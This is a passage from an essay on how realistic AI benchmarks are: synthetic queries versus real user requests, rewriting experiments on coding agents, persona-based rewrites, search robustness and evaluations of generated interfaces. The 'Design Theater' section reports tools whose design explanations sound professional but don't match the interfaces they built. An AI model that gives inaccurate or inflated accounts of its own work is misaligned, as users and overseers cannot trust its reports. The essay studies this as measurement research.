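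A typical real query names a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" ("Human anatomy"), without saying what the person wants to know about it. GPT-5.2's prompt included real queries as examples of style, but the queries it wrote were three times as long. The prompt also told it to make every query understandable on its own, which takes more words.

The keyword rewrites show how hard it is to imitate users by instruction. Their average length is close to that of real queries, but nearly all are keyword phrases of similar length, while real visitors type single words, fragments, full questions and the occasional paragraph. An evaluator who compared only average length would conclude that the imitation had worked.

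The three synthetic sets all derive from the same articles and cover the same topics, so the differences between them come from wording. The real queries cover whatever visitors wanted to look up, so comparing them with a synthetic set mixes wording with topic, as in Warsaw. This limits what we can infer from Hussain and Nielbo's finding that using the synthetic sets greatly inflates the estimate of how many queries need a language model's help before the search.

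### When people write the benchmark queries

An earlier comparison found a much smaller difference. *STARK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for searching three large databases, which cover products on Amazon, academic papers and biomedicine. Language models wrote more than 33,000 queries for it. To compare these with human writing, the researchers recruited 31 people, who wrote 263 queries.

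Wu and colleagues found that the synthetic queries covered most of the styles in the human ones. The two sets also had similar numbers of correct answers per query, which suggests they were about equally ambiguous. But the human queries contained more unusual expressions. One person asked for a "fat cross and road tire", and another, describing a patient's symptoms, wanted the name of "this sneaky bone-killing culprit".

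The 31 participants were not end users. They followed detailed instructions to write queries for a benchmark, so their texts are benchmark items too, and the result is weak evidence that generated queries are realistic. The Warsaw and lex.dk studies found a large gap between generated text and text from people with needs of their own, while Wu and colleagues found a small one between generated text and text that people wrote on instruction. The studies differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that a writer's purpose matters at least as much as whether the writer is human.

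Naturalness ratings also don't reliably show whether a query resembles what users write. Wu and colleagues showed samples of the synthetic queries to 63 people, and on average 94% rated them neutral or better for naturalness. Most of those queries have around 16 words. Gemini Notebook's questions in Warsaw average almost the same length, and the question rewrites for lex.dk are only slightly shorter. A well-formed question of about 15 words seems natural to a reader, but it is about twice as long as what people typed into the encyclopedia or wrote in the student survey.

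### How construction creates the difference

Benchmark makers' accounts of how they create prompts explain much of the gap. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, starts from a list of 56 features that a reviewer might check in a picture, such as correct anatomy. The makers choose at least three of these features for each prompt. Two language models then draft a prompt that tests all the chosen features and note how it does so.

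Next, professional artists review the drafts. They may discard a prompt that is trivial, ambiguous or does too little to distinguish models, and they rewrite prompts that test the chosen features only vaguely. Each rule makes the benchmark a better measure but also removes prompts like those a casual user might send.

Li and colleagues do try to represent such users. They made half of their 1,000 prompts short because they expect novices to prefer brief descriptions. But a short English prompt can have up to 235 characters, or about 40 words, and must still test at least three features, so even the short prompts are fairly detailed. "Dog on a beach" has 14 characters, and a reviewer could reasonably discard it as trivial. Li and colleagues also count resemblance to casual requests as a weakness of earlier benchmarks, whose very short prompts, they write, "often reflect vague user requests".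 They argue that such prompts test one narrow thing at a time and miss the detailed instructions that professional creators write. That is a good reason for a benchmark aimed at professionals, but it doesn't make the benchmark representative of other users.

Other benchmarks filter similarly. Cookie-Bench reviewers remove trivial queries, and SWE-bench Verified reviewers removed issues that didn't specify the task well enough. MiroEval contains no original user queries. The eight-word minimum in Natural Questions would discard about 70% of the real queries from lex.dk and more than half of the Warsaw students' questions.

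More skilful writing would not close this gap, because the makers select against the very properties that distinguish users' requests.

### End users are not one population

The end users discussed so far were open-source programmers, students at one faculty, and visitors to one encyclopedia, each studied separately. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much groups of users differ in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million messages from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use their data. They kept the first message of each English conversation between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided these messages in three ways: into twelve successive periods, into eight groups of users according to how early they joined and how much they wrote, and into nine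 places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Their main measure, MAUVE, compares two collections of text. It uses an embedding model to group prompts with similar meanings into clusters, then calculates the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. The score drops when kinds of prompts that are common in either collection are rare in the other. A score of 1 means both collections fill the clusters in the same proportions, while a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

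Random samples from the whole of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, which shows how much difference to expect from chance. The average score was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places. However, the size of the shift depends on the measure. On a second measure, which estimates how well one set of prompts represents another, user groups scored 0.47, close to the 0.5 that means no shift.

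Differences in topic may help explain the very low score for places, because MAUVE doesn't separate topic from wording and people in different places may ask about different things. Language may also contribute, as one of the paper's examples, from Paris, is in French despite the restriction to English. A few prolific users could also dominate a place, since the measure counts prompts, not people. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reuse the same template.

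They also read 30 pairs of prompts for each of the three divisions. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain explicit instructions about format. An early user asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one gave the model a role, a structure and a set of guidelines for writing image prompts. In this small sample, users' prompts seem to have become somewhat closer in detail to benchmark items as users gained experience, so a collection of real requests can go out of date.

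The way people use coding agents changes quickly too. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. Between the April and September releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Kim and colleagues' 718 requests come from a snapshot about the size of the April release, so they cover an early and narrower group of users.

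Seegmiller and Preum's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This means that models trained on one group's prompts lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons when tested on another group's prompts, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. Seegmiller and Preum trained three small open models on one group's prompts, paired with answers from OpenAI's models. They tested each trained model on a different group's prompts, against a rival built from the same base model but trained on the test group's own prompts. GPT-4o judged which of the two answers to each prompt was better. A narrow loss counts as much as a heavy one, so the figure doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. It also applies to small models trained on one group's prompts, not to general-purpose chatbots.

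The average combines very different results from the three divisions. Models tested on a later period were fairly evenly matched with their rivals, losing 44% of their contests and winning 37%. Models tested on another user group or place lost almost 90% and won 1 or 2%. MAUVE scores don't explain this contrast, since they showed more shift between periods than between user groups. The contrast may be partly because a rival in the tests across time had trained on data from all periods up to the test period, including those the other model had trained on, whereas in the other tests the two models had trained on data from separate groups.

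## The same task in different words: controlled rewriting experiments

Researchers can measure how wording affects scores with a controlled rewriting experiment. They write one task in several ways, give every version to the same systems and score all the outputs by the same rule. If the rewriting has not changed the task, any difference in scores comes from the wording or from chance. Repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance alone.

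That condition is hard to meet because a model told to make a text more casual may also drop a date or soften a requirement. The effect of the lost information is then mistaken for an effect of style.

### Building the versions

Kim and colleagues started from the 1,229 SWE-bench tasks they had compared with real requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the text of each task into the kinds of information described earlier, without changing a word. It then rewrote each part in the majority style of real requests: casual, phrased as a command, confident, and without "I". Code, error messages and file paths stayed unchanged. The researchers could then assemble any combination of parts, such as the problem alone or the problem plus the desired behaviour. All versions of a task share the same repository and tests, and the paper calls them a task family.

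The method requires tasks that already contain every kind of information, and only 302 did. Another 101 tasks, all bug reports, lacked just the environment details, so the researchers added these from the software container in which the benchmark runs the task. Two people then checked 100 sampled cases at each stage. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched their verdicts on 97% of the sorting cases and 99% of the rewriting cases, so the researchers used it to check all 403 candidates. They dropped 22 for bad sorting and none for bad rewriting. That left 381 families, made up of 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

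The main test used one realistic version from each family. About three-quarters of these state only the problem or the feature, and the rest add miscellaneous detail, in line with the real requests. One reads, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

Seven models from five developers attempted every task in both wordings, three times each. All of them ran for up to 100 steps in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which a model can only run shell commands.

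### The cost of a sparse request

Every model solved fewer tasks from the realistic versions. The table lists the models by their success rate on the original wording.

| Model | Original wording | Realistic wording | Fall in points | Fall on bug fixes | Fall on feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
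| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or 13.6% of a model's original score. The average fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for feature requests, probably because a feature request almost has to state the behaviour the user wants, while a bug report can describe a crash without indicating what should happen instead.

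The agents did little extra work to make up for what the requests left out. Six of the seven models took more steps, but only 1.8% more on average, and their cost per task rose by 6.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 took slightly fewer steps and cost slightly less.

The 6.4 points may overstate the gap for SWE-bench as a whole. Only tasks with every kind of information qualified. About a quarter of the benchmark's bug reports never state the desired behaviour, so they have less information to lose. The selected tasks are also harder than the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in their original wording, compared with 63.0% of the tasks that Kim and colleagues left out.

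### Style or information?

The realistic versions differ from the originals in both style and information. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers ran the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on a longer series of versions. The first change affects only the style, and each later one removes another kind of information. The table below shows the success rates on bug fixes, averaged across the four models.

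| Version of the bug report | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 56.2% |
| Casual style, all information kept | 56.2% |
| Additional information removed | 54.5% |
| Environment removed as well | 55.1% |
| Steps to reproduce removed as well | 54.4% |
| Desired behaviour removed as well | 46.4% |

Changing the style made no difference on average. Removing three kinds of information lowered scores by less than two points in total, and one model, MiMo V2.5, did significantly better without the environment details. Then removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by a further 8.0 points, and each of the four models lost between 7 and 9 points.

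Kim and colleagues removed the desired behaviour last, so its removal might have hurt only because nothing else was left to make up for it. To test this, they removed it from four fuller versions, using the two DeepSeek models, and scores still fell by 6.4 to 10.4 points. A longer request doesn't help much if it contains the wrong things. Reports with the problem and the desired behaviour beat reports with the problem and miscellaneous detail by 3.8 to 6.1 points, but real users tend to add miscellaneous detail.

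For feature requests, including the user's motivation had a similar but less certain effect. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but about half of that drop came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only model with a significant loss.

Part of the 8-point loss may come from sensible fixes that fail the tests rather than from worse programming. Some users would have been happy with those fixes, so the drop in score could overstate the harm to users.

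None of the eight style comparisons, one for each of the four models on each type of task, was statistically significant. Average changes ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 0.9, but the individual estimates are imprecise. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so style could matter as much for that model as a missing statement of the desired behaviour. An equivalence test would be needed to show that the effect of style is negligible.

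The change of style was also mild. In blind comparisons, people judged the rewritten text more casual than the original 82% of the time and more like a command 97% of the time. But GPT-5.4 wasn't instructed to include typos, fragments or rambling, and the published examples are tidy sentences, so the result applies to casual but competent prose.

### Two reversals in 21 pairs

Some models lost twice as many points as others under sparse wording, so the effect of wording depends on the model. The only change in the ranking was that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The seven models form 21 pairs, of which 19 kept their order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here it is (19 − 2) / 21, or 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

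Both reversals involved models whose scores were already roughly equal on the original wording. MiMo V2.5 Pro trailed Qwen3.7 Plus by 1.0 point and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 0.6, while the three models' scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points.

Kim and colleagues report that the gap between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus shifted by 3.7 points. The averages in the table imply a shift of only 1.5 points, from a Qwen lead of 1.0 to a MiMo lead of 0.5. Both figures come from the same runs. In the averages, a task that a model solves in one of three runs counts as a third of a success. For the significance tests, the researchers counted a task as solved only if the model solved it in at least two of the three runs, which can enlarge or shrink a gap.

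The 1.5 figure is closer to what someone would see when running an agent once per task. The 3.7 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.3 and a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence for one pair selected out of 21.

DeepSeek V4 Pro led on both wordings, so the original ranking was right for a buyer who wanted the best of the seven. The bottom three places didn't change either. The ranking would have misled someone choosing between Qwen3.7 Plus and MiMo V2.5 Pro, mostly because of price. Qwen's one-point lead disappeared on the realistic requests, where Qwen cost 16.1 cents per task, about two and a half times MiMo's 6.5 cents.

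### Rewriting in 1,200 voices

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, also tried to vary style alone and found larger effects. They combined 100 characters with 12 attributes of age, education, native language and gender or sexual identity to make 1,200 personas, which are short descriptions of people, such as an elderly taxi driver. A language model then rewrote benchmark items as each persona would, under instructions to keep the key information and add nothing.

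The items came from three benchmarks. CoQA has questions about passages of text, CosmosQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and DS-1000 has programming problems in data science. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered them. The models also answered versions rewritten in standard American English, to separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting itself.

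On average, scores for the worst quarter of personas were 20% lower than for the best quarter on CoQA, 11% lower on CosmosQA and 28% lower on DS-1000. The paper's text gives these differences as percentage points, but the chart they come from plots relative change, and the absolute differences are smaller. For the model Qwen-3-32B, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.73 on CosmosQA and from 0.18 to 0.12 on DS-1000.

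Sorting personas by score and then comparing the top with the bottom will always produce some gap. The effect is more likely to be real if the same personas lower the scores of different models. They did on CoQA, where the average correlation between models was 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and 0.07 on CosmosQA, so the CosmosQA gap is probably either noise or specific to each model.

Lost information may explain much of the strong result on CoQA, because the rewriting covered the passage that contains the answers. In one original passage, a neighbour's daughter called Nicole bought the house next door last October and is now in Shanghai. In the version by one of the worst-scoring personas, the daughter has no name, bought the house "a while back" and is in China, so a question about the month or the city could not be answered.

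To guard against this, Truong and colleagues used a language model to check each rewritten passage and kept those that still contained the answers to at least 75% of the questions. They report similar results when they kept only the questions whose answers were still in the passage. But CoQA scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer written for the original passage. A model that reads "tablet" and answers "tablet" could lose credit if the reference is "iPad". Missing answers and mismatched references would both lower every model's score on the same personas, which is the pattern the correlation shows.

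Fourteen personas ranked in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks, and nine of these were described as "less than high school-educated". The lowest-ranked personas' passages were at about an eighth-grade reading level, compared with eleventh to twelfth grade for the highest-ranked. Simple prose is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the original CoQA passages are nearly as simple. Truong and colleagues warn that the personas reflect a model's assumptions about how such people write, rather than how they actually write.

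Most of the ten models moved only one or two places in the rankings. In a simulation based on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14, depending on the personas. But the simulation changed one model's score and kept its competitors' scores fixed. If the same personas lower all the models' scores, as they partly do on DS-1000, most of that movement would cancel out.

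### When "style" includes vagueness

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used a broader set of rewrites. They took 12,000 instructions covering tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one twice under each of five strategies:

- paraphrasing it thoroughly
- surrounding it with irrelevant facts or fiction
- moving it into a very different register, such as a legal contract
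- making it vaguer, with words like "roughly" and "if applicable"
- adding typos, bad punctuation and odd spacing

Each instruction had 11 versions, including the original, which made 132,000 versions in total. The model Qwen-plus answered every version, and another model, Grok-4-fast, graded the answers from 1 to 100.

The scores varied considerably across the 11 versions, and more so on instructions with low average scores. On the researchers' fitted line, an average score of 80 corresponds to a standard deviation of 12.6 points across versions. They call this relation a scaling law and conclude that performance and robustness have shared linguistic causes.

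Much of the relation could be arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and the eleventh scores 20, that one failure lowers the average to 84 and raises the standard deviation from zero to more than 20. The instructions to the grader, Grok-4-fast, also inflate the spread. It received all 11 answers together and was told to use the full range and to give different scores even to answers that differed only subtly. Each version got only one answer, so the spread also includes ordinary run-to-run variation.

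Two of the five strategies also change more than style. Irrelevant context adds information, and "if applicable" can turn a requirement into an option. The main results pool all five strategies, so they don't show how much effect a plain paraphrase or a few typos would have on their own.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the information in a prompt affects the results. Xie and colleagues built a program that adds technical terms and explicit instructions to a prompt. On coding tasks, the standard deviation of the grades fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77.2 to 83.2. In the paper's example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for a particular algorithm, QuickSort. The outputs vary less because the prompt now specifies something that the user left open. On creative writing tasks, the same program lowered the average from 78.9 to 72.6.

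### Search queries with the same key terms

A search system compares the query with the documents directly, so small changes in wording can matter more. In *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,516 product searches in three Amazon categories. For each product, a language model wrote candidate queries that used the same five key terms once each and differed only in connecting words and sentence structure. The researchers used customers' past reviews to model how each customer builds sentences, then picked two queries, each fitting a different customer.

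They ran the queries through five retrieval systems and two language models that reorder search results. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which only one query brought the product into the top ten, out of all pairs in which at least one did. Averaged over the three categories, this was 28% for BM25, the word-matching formula, and 24% for GTE-base, which compares the meanings of whole texts. SPLADE, a neural system that learns how much weight to give each word and adds related ones, averaged 12%. ColBERTv2, which matches texts word by word using embeddings, reached 37% and 39% in two of the categories.

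BM25 ignores word order, and both queries contain the same key terms. Its 28% must therefore come from the connecting words, such as "looking" or "with", that occur in some product descriptions but not others. Few people would consider these words part of their request.

The percentages are high partly because the measure leaves out pairs in which both queries fail, and because the researchers chose, for each product, the two customers whose sentence structures differed most. A change in the result isn't always a loss, since neither query in a pair is the "correct" version. The queries are complete first-person sentences, so they don't cover the keyword fragments that many people type.

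In a second test, which did measure losses, Liang and colleagues misspelled up to three words in each query, basing the errors on the same customer's past mistakes. The share of queries that returned the product in the top ten fell by 10.1 points for BM25 and by 5.8 points for GTE-base. If BM25 had led GTE-base by less than about four points on clean queries, it would have fallen behind on the misspelled ones.

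The spelling test also shows that the line between style and information depends on the system. One of the paper's examples misspells "lactose-free" as "lacseto-free". A person reads both as the same requirement, but a system that matches exact words misses the misspelled one.

### Scoring rules that react to style

Before any of these experiments, researchers had argued for testing several wordings. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions that benchmarks place before their questions, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had an average of about 175 to 240 checked paraphrases per task. The model rankings from different paraphrases agreed strongly on only two of those 25 tasks.

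Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that testing with a single instruction shows very little, even about which model is better. They recommended testing many paraphrases and summarizing the results to suit the purpose. The average suits someone who cares about robustness, while the best result suits a developer who will tune the prompt anyway.

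Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks score answers by matching an exact string or comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. A new instruction may lead a model to give the right answer in a different form, which these methods then mark wrong. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates, and compared these methods with using a language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

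The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Switching to the language model judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point and raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, whose scoring program already recognises equivalent formulas, the correlation was 0.96 under both scoring methods.

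Better scoring didn't remove the effect everywhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and a mix of right and wrong across templates for the other 27%.

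### Why coding agents reacted so little to style

Differences in scoring explain part of the contrast with RealSWE. Its tests run the repaired code, so the wording of the agent's explanation and the way it writes the code don't affect the result, as long as the code behaves correctly. CoQA and the exact-match benchmarks give credit for particular words, and an evaluation that measures one product's rank in a list can detect a change from tenth place to eleventh.

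The effect of rewording also depends on where the answer comes from. A coding agent uses the request mainly to find the right part of a repository, and can then read and run the code. "The loader crashes" and "loader's broken, fix it" both lead it to the same file. A search engine has only the query, and a model answering a CoQA question has only the passage, which in the persona experiment was also in the new style.

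RealSWE's rewriter also left code, error messages and file paths untouched, and these are often the most useful part of a bug report. A misspelled function name might have hurt the agents' performance much more than a casual tone. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that changing tone and sentence form has little effect on a coding agent if the technical content stays intact. That claim doesn't extend to typos in the technical content or to search.

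### What these rewrites leave out

Language models wrote nearly all the rewrites in these experiments, and models imitating users write more uniformly than real users do, as the keyword queries for the Danish encyclopedia showed. Kim and colleagues gave every task the single most common style, so their results provide little evidence about unusual requests.

Deleting the desired behaviour from every bug report also differs from how users leave it out. Users may omit it mostly when it is obvious, for example when a page should load, but the experiment removed it even when an agent couldn't have guessed it. The measured loss could therefore be larger than the loss in practice. On the other hand, some users omit the behaviour because they haven't decided what they want. The experiment has no such cases, because every task comes from a report whose author had decided.

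The agents in RealSWE received one message and no follow-up. In real sessions, users often send corrections, so a failed first attempt may delay the task by a few minutes rather than cause it to fail. The experiment did not measure how many of the failures a second message would have fixed.

It also left out the strongest models of its time, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. A stronger model might infer the desired behaviour from the surrounding code more often. The seven tested models show no sign of this trend, since the model with the highest original score lost 8.0 points and the one with the lowest lost 4.0.

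## Generated interfaces judged against design guidelines

The coding agents in RealSWE lost points when a request left out the desired behaviour, because the benchmark's tests still checked for it. Evaluators rarely use such tests on generated interfaces, since many different pages could satisfy the same request. They often judge the pages against design guidelines instead, which can also include requirements that a request never mentions.

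### How a page gets its score

Some guidelines are precise enough for a program to check. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, set a minimum contrast between text and background, for example. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites and ran three checking programs on them. Their score combines VP, the share of page elements with a fault, and CB, the share of the checkable criteria that the site violates at least once:

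Score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

A site with faults in 10% of its elements that violates 10% of the criteria would score 90.

Other guidelines need a human judge. The best known are Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics from the 1990s. One of them, visibility of system status, is that a design should keep users informed about what is going on (*Will AI also replace inspectors?*, 2025). Another, user control and freedom, is that people need a way back because they often do things by mistake. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge 27 generated interfaces on all ten heuristics, as well as on accessibility, appearance, errors and whether the interface contained what the prompt specified.

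### Cues to a guideline

A request can point to a guideline without naming it. Suppose a designer and a restaurant owner each ask for a booking page (both requests are invented for illustration). The owner types "make a booking page for my restaurant". The designer writes:

"Build a booking page for a 40-seat restaurant. Guests choose a date and time, enter their details and confirm. Our reservation system can take ten seconds to respond. Guests often pick the wrong day and notice only after they confirm. Many of our regulars are in their seventies and book on their phones."

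| Cue in the designer's brief | Guideline | What a judge would look for |
|---|---|---|
| The system can take ten seconds | Visibility of system status | A sign that the booking is going through |
| Guests notice the wrong day too late | User control and freedom | A way to change or cancel the booking |
| Older guests book on phones | WCAG criteria for contrast and button size | Readable text and large buttons |

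The owner's request contains none of these cues, although the owner would probably want all three features. A good tool might make the text readable by default, but it would have to be told, or find out, that the reservation system is slow. A low score on the owner's request could mean that the tool has poor defaults or that it lacked information it needed.

Benchmark prompts for interfaces tend to resemble a designer's brief. *UI-Bench* (2025) uses 30 prompts written by GPT-5, each at least 150 words long, and the three prompts written by Huq and colleagues range from 225 to 680 words. By contrast, the 369 real requests in *WebCraftBench* (2026) have a median length of 105 characters, though the longest has almost 38,000. *WebCompass* (2026) found everyday requests too vague to score automatically, so it had a language model play a product manager and expand each one into a design document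 covering content, appearance and interactive behaviour. The resulting items may therefore contain cues that the original requests lacked.

Trained professionals don't always write detailed briefs either. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) describes an "articulation gap" among practitioners, who struggle to put their design intentions into prompts.

### When the checklist comes from the request

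A longer request can also lower a score if the evaluator bases the checklist on the request. Suppose a tool returns the same page for both restaurant requests, with a working booking form but none of the three features in the table. The page would score 25% on a checklist based on the designer's brief, which would contain the form and the three features, but 100% on one based on the owner's request, which would contain only the form.

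Something like this seems to have happened in *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 language models on 1,572 real requests from a commercial service, and two agents on 165 of those requests. It combined 24 quality measures into one score. Three of these, with 36% of the total weight, compare the page with a checklist drawn from the request.

Interfaces generated from vague requests scored 0.06 standard deviations above the average, while those from clear requests scored almost exactly the average. The best model was 0.14 above the average for all requests. Colloquial requests also led to slightly higher scores than technical ones. After inspecting the outputs, Liu and colleagues concluded that vague requests leave more freedom, while clear ones set strict constraints that are easy to violate.

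This result doesn't show that vagueness improves a page. The vague and clear requests were for different pages, only 78 requests were vague, and each model made one page per request. The researchers had also merged requests from multi-turn conversations into single texts, so some are more complete than what the user first typed. The result does show that a test of wording needs the same checklist for every version of a task.

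### Design Theater

Imteyaz and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the two principles for each of their 24 tasks before writing the prompt. Eight tasks were about structure, or how a page organises information. Eight were about styling, such as colour and readability. The other eight were functional, such as a reservation flow in which people choose a date and time, enter their details and confirm.

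Within each group, later tasks were harder. They had more kinds of user, more competing requirements, more specialised constraints such as bilingual content or low literacy, and worse consequences if the design failed.

Five tools each attempted every task once, producing 120 interfaces. The researchers left the tools on their default settings but added to every prompt a single instruction to use only HTML, CSS and JavaScript, without outside libraries or web searches.

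Their main measure for present purposes is the *Principle Adherence Score* (PAS). For one interface it is:

PAS = (P₁ + P₂) / 2

P₁ is 1 if the interface implements the first principle and 0 if it doesn't, and P₂ is defined the same way for the second. An interface can therefore score only 0, 0.5 or 1. A tool's overall score is its average over the 24 tasks, which equals the share of the 48 principles that it implemented.

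All five tools also explained their design choices. A second measure, the *Thinking Fidelity Score* (TFS), compares these explanations with the interfaces. Evaluators listed every concrete statement, such as a promise of keyboard-accessible tabs, and gave each one 1 if the interface fully carried it out, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. TFS is the average of these marks. "Design Theater" refers to explanations that sound professional but don't match the interface.

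| Tool | PAS, structural | PAS, styling | PAS, functional | PAS, overall | TFS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Bolt | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Claude | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT implemented 35 of the 48 principles, and Firebase Studio implemented 14. The 95% confidence intervals for these two tools don't overlap, but the intervals for Bolt, v0 and Claude overlap almost completely. On functional tasks, four of the five tools scored 0.06 or below.

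Disagreement between evaluators is unlikely to explain these results. Two evaluators scored each interface independently, then settled their differences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 for PAS and 0.70 for TFS, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Claude had the highest TFS but only the fourth-highest PAS. On functional tasks, its TFS was 0.85, but it implemented only one of the 16 principles. Claude mostly built what it had announced, which suggests that its plans rarely included the functional principles. The ban on libraries may have contributed, as Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge, because interactive features take more work without libraries. The tools also ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current versions may do better.

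Later studies with newer models suggest that tools handle stated requirements much better than implied ones. Huq and colleagues' prompts listed the functions each website needed, and the sites passed an average of 97.8% of the functional tests. Yet all 90 sites had text with too little contrast, so none was fully accessible. No agent ran a check specifically for accessibility.

Huq and colleagues then reran 24 of the configurations with a file of general accessibility guidance in the agent's workspace, and again with a file about contrast. The general guidance raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1, and the contrast file cut the share of elements with contrast faults from 12.5% to 4.0%, so the agents could produce more accessible pages than they did by default. But the general guidance also lowered the score for working functions by 19 points, which shows that adding requirements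 can make other aspects of a page worse. The guidance came from the system rather than the user's request. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a designer's own style rules.

### What Design Theater leaves open

Imteyaz and colleagues intended their prompts to reflect how novices ask for interfaces, but they wrote all the prompts themselves. Because they started from the design principles, every prompt contains a cue to each principle it tests, whereas a real user's request may contain no such cues.

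The study also has no version of each prompt without the cues, so a high PAS has two possible explanations. ChatGPT may have scored 0.94 on structural tasks because it recognised from the cues what the scenarios called for, or because it groups related content sensibly on every page. A terse request would lower its score if it relied on the cues, but would make little difference if it groups content well by default.

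The functional scores can't help to decide between these explanations, because most tools were already near the floor with the cues present.

Because the study ran each task only once, it can't separate a tool's consistent weaknesses from bad luck on one attempt. Sawicki and colleagues found large differences between runs when they gave each of three models from early 2025 the same prompt three times. Claude's three versions of a chat interface scored 74%, 62% and 39% of the available points, and the other two models' scores for the same task varied by 20 and 26 points. These differences occurred even though the prompts told the models to act as experts in interface design, so expert-style wording didn't guarantee consistent results.

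Automatic scores also vary considerably between runs. Huq and colleagues ran 12 configurations three times each, and the best and worst accessibility scores for a configuration differed by 6.6 points on average. The four models' average scores ranged from 84.8 to 92.9, and two of them were only one point apart. If a researcher ran a detailed and a terse prompt once each and found a five-point difference, chance could easily explain it.

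### Similar pages from different tools

A third measure in Design Theater, the *Design Homogeneity Index* (DHI), compares the pages that each pair of tools produced for the same task, so it might seem to provide evidence of convergence. An image model trained on interfaces compares the pages' general appearance, and two other methods compare their colours and the arrangement of their components. Imteyaz and colleagues report the three results separately, with lower numbers meaning more similar pages.

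The average distance in appearance ranged from 0.119 for Claude and v0 to 0.151 for ChatGPT and Firebase Studio, and in layout from 0.181 to 0.211. Colours varied more, from 20.6 to 39.7 on a different scale. The researchers conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout.

The narrow ranges show that all pairs of tools were about equally far apart. Judging whether 0.119 or 0.151 is a small distance would require a baseline, such as the distance between two pages from one tool or between two human designs. Since all five tools received the same prompt, the index can't show whether different wordings lead to the same page.

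### Changing the brief

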